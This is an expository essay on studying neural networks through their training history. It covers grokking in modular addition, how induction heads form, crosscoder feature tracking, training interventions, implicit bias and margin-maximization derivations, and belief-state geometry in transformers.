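Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist at Boston University, accepts that researchers can find striking patterns in finished networks but doubts that they can always tell what the patterns are for. In *Interpretability Creationism*, she compares these researchers to Europeans who believed for centuries that a nesting bird was honoured to find a cuckoo's egg among its own. The bird looked more like a victim once people considered how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

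A structure in a network might be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, meaning that it mattered early in training but no longer does. It might be a side effect of training that never did anything. Or it might have been a necessary step towards something else, as sensitivity to light had to come before the eye. A researcher who sees only the final weights can easily mistake one of these for a working part and tell what biologists call a just-so story, a pleasing account of a trait's purpose with little evidence.

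In Saphra's main example, some language models give similar internal representations to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. These models may build up sentences hierarchically, from phrases within phrases, or the pattern may come from word frequencies alone, since "football" and "match" often occur together while "uncle" and "football" do not. Training history helps to choose between these explanations. Models first learn relations between nearby words, and they learn long-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short phrases they have already learned. This makes her more confident that some models really are hierarchical.

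Many researchers would test such a claim by altering a component of the finished network. In the 2025 Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra explained why she doesn't consider this sufficient. If switching off a neuron ruins a model's French, the neuron might be responsible for French, or it might only interact strongly with parts that are. In the two-weight model y = abx with a = 1 and b = 2, for example, setting a to zero makes every output zero, even though b does all the doubling. Here, though, reading the weights is enough to avoid the mistake, and knowing how training produced them wouldn't help.

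Her other example in the interview is about neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. This shows that networks can do without them, but a network that has them may still use them. Experiments on finished networks had already raised doubts about their importance. Lindsay reports that the damage from removing a neuron isn't strongly related to how selective the neuron is. A careful study of the finished network could therefore have corrected this story too.

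Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* later described what better evidence would look like. The tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird, lays eggs with markings unique to each mother. European scientists thought the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton suggested that they help the bird recognise its own eggs and reject those of the cuckoo finch, a parasite. The evidence for his view includes a natural experiment: birds that spread to islands without such parasites lost their egg markings over generations.

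The essay applies the same standards to *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that control how much each token draws on the others. Saphra and her colleagues studied models that learn by predicting hidden words. Some heads in these models link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The evidence about whether these links matter comes from both finished models and training.

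| Type of evidence | Finished models | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Certain heads reliably link grammatically related words | The pattern appears abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and scores on a grammar test jump soon afterwards |
| Correlation | Among 25 models with different seeds, a stronger pattern did not go with better grammar or lower loss | None reported |
| Intervention | Removing these heads does more harm than removing others | Suppressing the pattern keeps grammar scores low, and promoting it makes them jump earlier |

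The interventions on training are good evidence that these models need the pattern to learn grammar. They don't show whether a finished model still uses it, because a structure can be necessary for acquiring an ability and unused afterwards. Removing the heads from a finished model tests that more directly, but removal may do damage for unrelated reasons if other parts of the network have become entangled with the heads, a weakness that the training interventions help offset.

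Saphra concedes in her first essay that watching training can't establish causes by itself. Researchers also have to intervene, as biologists studying antibiotic resistance do when they expose bacteria to antibiotics. She also concedes that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a neuron responds to a certain property of the input. She advises researchers who have analysed a final model to repeat the analysis on a few checkpoints, which takes little extra work, and see whether they still believe their explanation. She had needed checkpoints herself to show that the clusters among her fine-tuned models did not simply separate faster runs from slower ones.

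### Two questions about the same network

Biologists have long distinguished between how a trait works and how it evolved. In 1961 Ernst Mayr separated *proximate* causes, which operate within an organism, from *ultimate* causes in its evolutionary past. A warbler's migration has both kinds of cause, and the two explanations are compatible. The warbler flies south because shortening days and cold air trigger a change in its body. It also does so because its ancestors ate insects, and birds that stayed for the winter starved.

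Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions in 1963. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, restate them for AI systems. With the induction circuit as the example, they would be roughly as follows:

- *Mechanism*: how does the circuit find the earlier token and copy the one after it?
- *Development*: how did the data, architecture and training procedure produce the circuit?
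- *Function*: what is the circuit good for? (Text repeats itself, so copying lowers the loss.)
- *Evolution*: why do developers build the kind of model that has such circuits? The answer may involve market forces as well as engineering.

Macmillan's *Tinbergen's Questions*, a section of a biology textbook, notes that different answers to "Why does a bird sing?" can all be correct. It adds that a song may have begun as a way to claim territory and now serve to attract mates, so a trait's origin alone doesn't show its present use. Likewise, an account of how a network was trained may not show how it works now.

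Training doesn't fit neatly into the biological scheme. He and colleagues count it as development, while Saphra compares it to evolution. It changes one individual step by step, as development does, but favours whatever scores well, as evolution does. The more important distinction is between what the network does now and how it came to do it. People may be inclined to treat only the first as a real explanation. According to psychological research summarised in *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), human explanations tend to pick out the causes closest to an event. This tendency doesn't make the nearest cause the most useful one to know.

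The model y = abx shows what each kind of explanation can do. If training ends at a = 1 and b = 2, the weights alone show that an input of 3 gives 6, and how to change a weight to make the output 9. They don't show why training didn't end at a = 2 and b = 1, because that depended on the starting weights. Predicting the result of training on the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6) instead also requires the recipe.

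For a real network, an account of the mechanism can show whether a part is in use, what the network will do with an unfamiliar input, and where to intervene in the existing weights. These answers may be wrong if the account is wrong or covers only part of the network. An account of the origin can show why this mechanism formed rather than another, whether it would form again after retraining, and which changes to the data would have prevented it. Training history can also be evidence about the mechanism, as in Saphra's grammar example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, distinguishes this use of training data and checkpoints from explaining training for its own sake.

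Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI research has concentrated too much on finished models. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model was still biased. The paper calls on researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, and to work towards predicting the results of training, correcting a run that is going wrong, and eventually designing training to produce chosen properties. It warns that successful prediction doesn't prove understanding, since someone could fit a curve to past runs without knowing why it holds.

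Biderman and colleagues point out that explaining the training process has an advantage, because the explanation can apply to every model the process produces. This holds only for properties that those models share. If two random seeds lead to different algorithms, the training process explains why both are possible, but someone still has to examine the weights to find out which one a given network has.

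## Watching mechanisms form during training

A checkpoint is a working network, unlike a half-compiled program, which usually doesn't run. Researchers can apply the same tests to checkpoints from many points in training and see when each part of a mechanism appears. Saphra recommends doing this to check explanations of finished networks. It can also reveal things that the finished weights no longer contain.

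### Modular addition and grokking

The standard example is a one-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In this arithmetic, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

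The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for thousands of passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalization *grokking*. Judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to have learned nothing for most of that time and then suddenly learned addition.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the finished weights. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles, and picks the answer whose angle matches the total. It works with the sines and cosines of the angles, which it combines using two identities from school trigonometry:

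cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For example, five hours after 9 o'clock on a 12-hour clock is 2 o'clock. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° (cosine 0, sine −1) and 5 becomes 150° (cosine −0.87, sine 0.5). The identities give the sum a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which match 60°, the angle for 2. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

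The neighbouring answers score close to the right one, and with 113 numbers the best wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widens the gap by repeating the calculation with different angles per number and adding the scores. On the clock, a second calculation could use 150° per hour, which gives 1 and 3 a score of −0.87. The right answer then totals 2, and any other totals at most 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used five angles, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times 360°/113.

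The researchers tested this account by editing the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. This is good evidence that the network uses the trigonometric algorithm and that the rest of its output is mostly noise.

Because the researchers knew the frequencies, they could measure how much of the algorithm was present at each checkpoint. They used two measures. *Restricted loss* keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it falls as the addition circuit improves. *Excluded loss* removes those frequencies and tests the network on its training sums, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers. Together, the two measures divide training into three phases.

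| Phase | Passes through the data | Ordinary loss | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls on training sums, stays high on test sums | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat on both | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly on test sums | The weights shrink sharply as the memorized answers disappear |

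Weight decay probably causes the cleanup. It shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless the loss gradient counteracts it. The addition circuit gets the right answers with smaller weights than memorization needs, so once the circuit works, memorization keeps the weights larger without improving the answers. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure.

Someone with only the finished weights could recover the algorithm but would find little trace of the memorized answers that came before it. Most of the circuit formed over the 8,000 passes before the test score jumped, though they might assume it formed at the jump.

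However, both measures use frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found by decompiling the finished network, so nobody could have computed the measures during training. The researchers also could not predict when the jump would come. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically analyse the completed mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. Others have since tried to derive the addition algorithm mathematically.

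The training history did lead to new predictions. Varma and colleagues (2023), described in the same survey, explain grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that is more efficient under weight decay. Memorizing more examples takes larger weights, while the addition circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Memorization should therefore need smaller weights than the addition circuit when there are few enough examples. They predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorizing if they continued training it on a much smaller dataset, and it did.

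### The induction circuit and the bump in the loss

Language models go through a similarly abrupt change early in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through their checkpoints. They gave each model random sequences of tokens repeated twice, and scored each attention head on how strongly it attended to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. Heads that do this, called induction heads, are the second stage of the induction circuit. In models with at least two layers, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, perhaps 1–2% of the way through for a large model.

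During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text. The researchers compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, a difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th.

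The change shows up as a bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve doesn't steadily flatten out. This is unusual because the loss averages over so many kinds of text that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, wouldn't visibly change it. One-layer models, which can't build the two-stage circuit, had no bump.

Olsson and colleagues also looked at individual words in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. During the window, a model got much better at finishing "Dursleys", a name that recurs in the passage. It got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley". An induction circuit would produce that mistake, unlike a general improvement in reading.

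Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the timing depends mainly on two settings. These are B, the number of sequences in each training step, and C, the number of tokens in each sequence:

tokens before induction heads form ≈ e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per step, the formula gives about 46 million tokens, or 2,800 steps. With 512 sequences per step, it gives about 407 million tokens but only 780 steps. The correlation between the formula and the observed timing was 0.986 for models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. No one could find this regularity by examining a single set of final weights. The formula predicts when some heads will begin to perform this function, but not which ones.

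The attention heads that make up a circuit early in training may not be the ones that make it up at the end. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) scored every attention head at ten checkpoints of each of three open models, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Induction heads were present by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia, 10 billion in OLMo and 20 billion in OLMoE, whose first public checkpoint is at 20 billion. But only about a third of the heads that were in either the earliest circuit or the final one were in both. In OLMoE, the induction scores of the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the baseline to three times the baseline or less by the end of training. In OLMo, the circuit kept all its early heads and added others.

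Xu then removed groups of heads to see which of those that had dropped out still mattered. Some now attended mostly to the first token of the text and were no longer needed for induction. Others had come to specialize in detecting repeated tokens and were still needed, because induction depends on finding the repeat. The score therefore failed to identify some working parts of the circuit. A researcher who identified the circuit when it formed would be wrong about much of the final one, while studying only the final circuit would not reveal that the work had moved between heads during training.

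### Following features with crosscoders

Induction heads are easy to follow because researchers know what to look for. A language model has many thousands of other features, and nobody can write a separate test for each. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) instead used a *crosscoder*, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into a small number of features drawn from a large shared dictionary. They trained it on activations from many checkpoints at once, so that feature number 500 refers to the same thing at every checkpoint. The crosscoder gives each feature a separate direction and strength at each checkpoint, and a strength near zero means the feature is absent.

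Ge and colleagues applied it to a middle layer of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints that Pythia's developers released for each model, including all 20 from before step 10,000. Some features, mostly ones that respond to a particular token, existed in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Feature directions also turned by nearly 90 degrees around that step.

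The loss had already fallen steeply before then. Ge and colleagues found that, at that stage, the models had learned how common each token is and how often each token follows another. The loss was close to the lowest value that these frequencies alone allow. The researchers therefore divide training into a *statistical learning phase*, in which the model learns such frequencies, and a *feature learning phase*, in which it forms features that reduce the loss further.

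More complex features had a modest tendency to form later. Another language model rated 100 features for complexity on a five-point scale, and the correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.31. The sequence was clearer for features with a known role. In the larger model, features that record the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

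That is later than the roughly step 3,000 that Xu reports for induction heads in Pythia 1B. The models differ in size, but the studies also measure different things, since a head can copy tokens before the model has developed all its features for what to copy. A statement such as "induction forms at step 3,000" therefore needs to include the detection method.

Ge and colleagues also traced how the smaller model chooses the verb in phrases like "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the end of the intervening phrase. Different features contributed most at different points in training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found similar turnover in Pythia-1B by comparing checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Features for whole grammatical categories replaced detectors for particular tokens, even after the model's accuracy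 had stopped improving, so a test of behaviour alone would have missed the change.

### Looking for structure before knowing the algorithm

Researchers in developmental interpretability hope to avoid recovering the algorithm first. They look for large changes in a network's internal organization during training and treat each one as a sign of a structure worth investigating. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea from biologists, who track how cells differentiate in an embryo. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, they study a two-layer transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads.

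They used *susceptibilities*, which measure how much one part of a network responds to a small shift in the training data, here making one token slightly more common after a certain passage. To estimate the response without retraining, they nudge the weights of one head at random, favouring nudges that keep the overall loss low, and check whether the nudges that do raise it also make that token less likely. If so, the head probably helps to predict the token. Doing this for every head gives 16 numbers for each token in its context.

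The researchers then used a standard method to flatten these lists of 16 numbers into a two-dimensional map, in which tokens that affect the heads in similar ways lie close together. They compared maps from steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. At step 9,000, most types of token were still mixed together in the main body of the map. By step 17,500 they had separated into bands, and the tokens that an induction circuit could predict lay along one side. Earlier work had shown that this model's induction circuit forms during this period, so the maps reflect a known change.

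By step 9,000, a new cluster of spaces had split off from the rest, and it later became what the researchers call the "spacing fin". The fin consists of spaces that follow other spaces, and tokens farther out along it have more spaces before them, up to several hundred. The model seems to count these preceding spaces in some way. Three other training runs with different seeds produced very similar maps, even though different heads were responsible.

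This reverses the order of the modular addition study, because the history suggested a structure that nobody had looked for. But Wang and colleagues haven't fully explained how the model counts spaces, and doing so would mean going back to the weights. The fin is also probably prominent partly because their tokenizer often treats spaces as separate tokens. And they don't know whether the method would be useful for a large model.

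### Testing causes by intervening in training

Induction heads and better use of context may appear together early in training because they have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues point out that their models might have learned a general way to pass information between layers at that time, which would make induction heads possible and also improve the use of context by other routes. They tested the connection by changing the architecture so that each head could directly use information about the token before the one it was looking at, which means induction no longer needs a second layer. One-layer models then improved at using context, and two-layer models improved earlier. This supports a causal role for induction, though the researchers consider it weak evidence about large models.

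A more recent experiment shows how timing could mislead. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) starts new language models from parts of models already trained on other data. When the earlier training was on English or on sequences of grammatical categories, the new model's advantage over an ordinary one grew as its induction heads formed. When the earlier training was on artificial sequences of brackets, the advantage peaked at about 15% before any of the models had induction heads, so it must have come from something else. A researcher who saw only the first two cases could have credited induction with the entire advantage.

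Watching a single training run can't establish what effect the data had either. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) followed two English constructions through Pythia's training. One was the embedded question ("I know what she bought"), and the other was the pseudo-cleft ("What she bought was a car"), which is about 15 times rarer. The model ended up using a shared mechanism for both, but developed it differently for the common construction and the rare one. Frequency is a plausible reason, but the two constructions also differ in other ways. Testing whether frequency is the cause would require changing the frequencies and training again.

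Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, ran the training interventions behind Saphra's grammar example, and she is one of the authors. To suppress or promote the links that some attention heads make between grammatically related words, they added a term to the loss of BERT, a model that predicts hidden words:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

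A positive λ penalizes the links and a negative λ rewards them. The grammar test asks the model to choose the acceptable sentence from a pair, so guessing would score 50%. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

| Training | Loss on hidden words | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Links rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Links penalized throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
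| Links penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Chen and colleagues call the links necessary for grammar. That seems too strong, because the model still scores 67%, well above chance, when the links are penalized. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it has lost. Penalizing attention between related words might also impair abilities other than grammar.

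Briefly penalizing the links made the model slightly better, though this advantage faded with longer training. The researchers think that the links compete with another useful strategy, which penalized models learn around step 6,000. If the penalty lasted much longer, the links never formed in the usual sudden way, even after it was lifted. Models did worst when the researchers removed the penalty while the other strategy was forming. The effect of the same change to the loss therefore depended on when it was made, which no one could tell from the final weights alone.

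Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, used a more precise intervention, which they call *clamping*, to find out why induction circuits form so suddenly. They trained a small two-layer transformer to label an image by finding a matching image earlier in the sequence and copying its label. From the start of training, they supplied the activations that some parts of the circuit would eventually have to produce, and watched the network learn the rest.

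The two-weight model y = abx shows how this can help. Suppose the examples are again (1, 2) and (2, 4), both weights start at 0.01, and the step size is 0.05. The loss starts at 10 and is still 9.4 after eight steps, but six steps later it is 0.005. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so neither moves much while both are tiny. If b is instead clamped at 1.41, its final value, the gap between ab and 2 halves at every step and the plateau disappears.

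Singh and colleagues found three interacting parts in the induction circuit, which record the previous token, find the match, and copy the answer. Each part learned fairly smoothly when the researchers clamped the other two, so a sudden drop in the loss doesn't require a sudden cause, such as an unusual batch of data. Consistent with this, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the examples with the most influence on induction heads occur evenly throughout training, although the heads form abruptly.

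Singh and colleagues also used clamping to separate two effects of the data. Increasing the number of image classes delayed the circuit's formation by making matching harder to learn, while increasing the number of labels delayed it by making copying harder. In the ordinary loss curve, both changes appear mainly as a later drop.

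## Deriving a network's algorithm from its data and loss

Nanda and colleagues found the addition algorithm by analyzing a network that had already learned it. If a training recipe works like source code, someone should be able to derive the algorithm from the recipe without training a network. Mathematicians have done this for some small networks, but they needed more than the data and the loss, because many networks usually fit the same data equally well.

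### Two weights and one constraint

A model with two inputs and two weights is enough to show the problem:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct output 2. The squared loss is then (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Any two weights that add up to 2 make the loss zero, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the example perfectly.

The slope of the loss is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 2) for both weights. Gradient descent therefore moves them by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them never changes. With a step size of 0.1, training from (0, 0) goes to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and ends at (1, 1). Training from (1, 0) goes to (1.2, 0.2), then (1.32, 0.32), and ends at (1.5, 0.5).

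| Starting weights | Final weights | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |

The trained models agree whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal, as they were in training. They disagree on (1, 0), and neither the data nor the loss makes one answer more correct than the other.

The implicit bias of gradient descent is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. Here, training ends at the perfect solution closest to the starting weights. From (0, 0), that is also the solution with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, which is 2 for (1, 1), 2.5 for (1.5, 0.5) and 4 for (2, 0). This bias comes from the starting point and the way gradient descent moves, not from the loss.

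Weight decay makes the preference explicit. Adding 0.01 × (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss leaves a single best solution, at about (0.995, 0.995), which training reaches from any start, but slowly. From (1, 0), the model fits the example almost perfectly within 20 steps, when the weights are about (1.48, 0.51). The difference between the weights then shrinks by 0.2% per step, so it takes about 2,300 steps to fall to 0.01. Simon and colleagues describe a general pattern for very weak weight decay, in which training first minimizes the loss, then shrinks the weights as far as it can without raising the loss again. The cleanup phase in grokking looks similar.

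The form of the penalty matters too. A penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values would not favor any of (1, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 0) over the others, since the sum is 2 in each case. A derivation therefore needs the exact penalty, and also the starting weights if the penalty leaves several solutions tied.

### Sines and cosines from the largest margin

A large enough network can learn modular addition in many ways, including by memorizing every sum. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani, Edelman and colleagues asked why training produces sines and cosines instead. They proved that, for a simplified network, a preference for small weights leads to sines and cosines.

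Their network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it has a weight u(a) for every possible first number, a weight v(b) for every second number, and a weight w(c) for every possible answer. When the network adds a and b, each neuron contributes

(u(a) + v(b))² × w(c)

to the score of answer c, and the network picks the answer with the highest total score.

The *margin* on a sum is the score of the right answer minus the score of the highest-scoring wrong answer, and a network's margin is its smallest margin on any sum. Doubling all the weights multiplies every score by eight, so comparing margins is fair only between networks whose weights have the same total size. An earlier theorem applies to training with the logarithmic loss that language models also use, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. It shows that as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalized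 loss approach the largest possible margin.

To find those networks, Morwani and colleagues used the symmetry of the task. No sum in modular arithmetic is special, so they gave all sums equal importance and asked which single neuron would add most to the average margin. Any list of weights is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. A neuron's contribution turns out to be proportional to the following total, which includes every frequency except zero:

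sum of (strength in u) × (strength in v) × (strength in w)

The limit on the size of the weights caps the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose it allows each of the three lists a strength of 1 at one frequency, so that the three strengths multiply to 1. If each list instead divides the same sum of squares equally between two frequencies, its strength at each is about 0.71. The product at each frequency is then about 0.35, and the two products add up to about 0.71. The best neuron therefore uses only one frequency. The offsets of its two input waves must also add up to the offset of its output wave, which suits a network that adds angles.

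As in Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the whole network needs more than one frequency to separate the right answer from its neighbours, and the margin is largest when it uses them all. Modulo 5, the frequencies are 72° and 144° per unit. The right answer scores 2, an answer that is off by one scores cos 72° + cos 144° = 0.31 − 0.81 = −0.5, and an answer that is off by two scores cos 144° + cos 288° = −0.81 + 0.31 = −0.5.

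The resulting theorem applies to addition modulo any prime p greater than 2 and networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons. In every network with the largest margin, each neuron uses one frequency, and each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies occurs in at least one neuron. The theorem also gives the largest margin, which is √(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1)).

Morwani and colleagues then trained networks of this kind by gradient descent. The margin approached the predicted value, almost every neuron used a single frequency, and all the frequencies were present. Other solutions fit every sum without such waves, but their margins are smaller and training didn't reach them. They also trained a network with ordinary weight decay and the more common ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its neurons had about 90% of their squared strength in a single frequency, so the prediction held approximately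 outside its assumptions.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The hidden neurons square their inputs, the training data contain every possible sum, and the penalty adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes, whereas ordinary weight decay adds up squares. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied met none of these conditions, and it relied mainly on five of its 56 possible frequencies. The theorem gives a good reason for the waves in that network but doesn't explain why it relied mainly on five frequencies. It identifies the networks with the lowest penalized loss, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent will find them.

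Nanda and colleagues had already found the waves when Morwani and colleagues derived them, so the derivation explained a known result. But the method extends to other tasks. In one, the input is a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and the network must learn the sign of the product of a few of them. Maximizing the margin requires weights of equal size on the relevant numbers and zero on the rest. A network trained with four relevant numbers out of ten had this structure.

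### Predicting the order of learning

A theorem about the largest margin describes only the end of training. For some simpler networks, researchers can solve the equations for all of training. Simon and colleagues give the example of *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but only multiply and add. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations for one version of these networks in 2014.

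The model y = abx is the smallest deep linear network. Suppose the data contain a pattern of strength c, which the product ab has to match, and write s for the current value of ab. With equal starting weights, a loss of ½(s − c)² and very small steps, s follows a simple equation:

rate of change of s = 2s(c − s)

Growth therefore starts with the same kind of plateau as in the earlier example with this model. A network with more inputs and outputs can learn several such patterns, each with its own equation. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at s = 0.0001, the stronger one is half learned at time 1.3, when the weaker one is still at about 0.001. The weaker one is half learned at time 4.6. The network therefore learns them one after the other, although no term in the loss specifies an order.

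The strengths measure how closely combinations of inputs go with combinations of outputs in the dataset, so anyone could calculate them before training and forecast the order in which the network will learn the patterns. The exact solution requires uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and starting weights that already line up with the patterns. A deep linear network can also compute only weighted sums of its inputs, so it can't learn anything like an induction circuit. But Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones.

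*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a nonlinear network that learns modular addition. It predicts that the network learns the waves one at a time, and that the loss levels off before each new one. In its example, with modulus 20, each number is encoded as a rotated copy of a list built from three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. This analysis complements the largest-margin account of where training ends by explaining how the waves arise.

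Some settings, such as the scale of a network's output, determine whether it learns features at all. Simon and colleagues trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights changed a great deal and clustered around the smaller network's features. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

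Theorists call the second kind of training "lazy". It is much easier to analyse, because the model behaves like a linear regression on features fixed by the architecture and the random starting weights. Theorists can accurately predict the test error of lazy networks from the data and architecture. But these networks' weights contain little for an interpretability researcher to discover, and they often need more data than networks that learn features.

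### Predicting what a network keeps track of

The derivations so far concern particular architectures. One can also start from the process that produces the data and work out what any good predictor has to remember. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that grew out of the study of chaotic systems.

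One of their examples is a source that produces 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next, and gives each a probability of 1/3. If a 1 arrives, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random digit, so the observer now believes that a random digit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is also 1, it must be the random digit, so the one after it will be 0.

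Each such set of probabilities is a *belief state*. If there are three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The source determines which points an observer can reach and how they are arranged.

A good predictor must sometimes distinguish belief states that give the same prediction for the next token. After either 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. A network that discarded this difference would predict worse one token later, so even a loss that scores only the next token favours keeping it.

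Shai and colleagues tested the theory on a process with three hidden states and three tokens, whose belief states form a fractal within a triangle. They trained a transformer on the process's output and used linear regression to look for the fractal in the network's activations, which were lists of 64 numbers. They found a two-dimensional projection of the activations that closely matched it. The match sharpened gradually during training and held for the 80% of inputs left out of the regression. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

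In another process, two random bits precede a third bit that is 1 if they differ. The theory gives 36 belief states, many with identical predictions for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The researchers found this arrangement only by combining the activations from all layers.

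This is a stronger test than the modular addition theorem, because the theory predicted the shape before anyone looked for it. But the theory predicts only what information the network holds, not how the network computes it. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) begins to explain how attention builds up the belief states. The theory also doesn't require the simple linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without it. Networks trained by gradient descent did have it, so something in training besides low loss favours it.

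Later work found a similar preference for representing independent processes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent processes, without showing the networks the separate outputs. One joint belief state for all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate ones would need only 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with the 135 that a joint representation would have needed.

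The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so a network that tracks them separately loses information. The networks' representations still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded to recover the lost accuracy. Anyone who derived the representation from the lowest possible loss would have missed the 10-dimensional stage and been wrong about a network whose training stopped early.

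In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) studied processes that influence each other and tested whether the network uses its belief states. They replaced its belief about one process with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original prediction and the one an ideal observer would make with the substituted belief, although the substitution worked less well for some other processes.

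They also predicted that hiding one process's outputs would make the data harder to predict, even though it looks simpler, because the observer can no longer track the two processes separately. In their example, the ideal observer's belief state grows from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks needed 16 dimensions on average with the full data and 27 with part of it hidden. These figures are some way off the theoretical ones, but the number of dimensions rose in all ten comparisons, as predicted.

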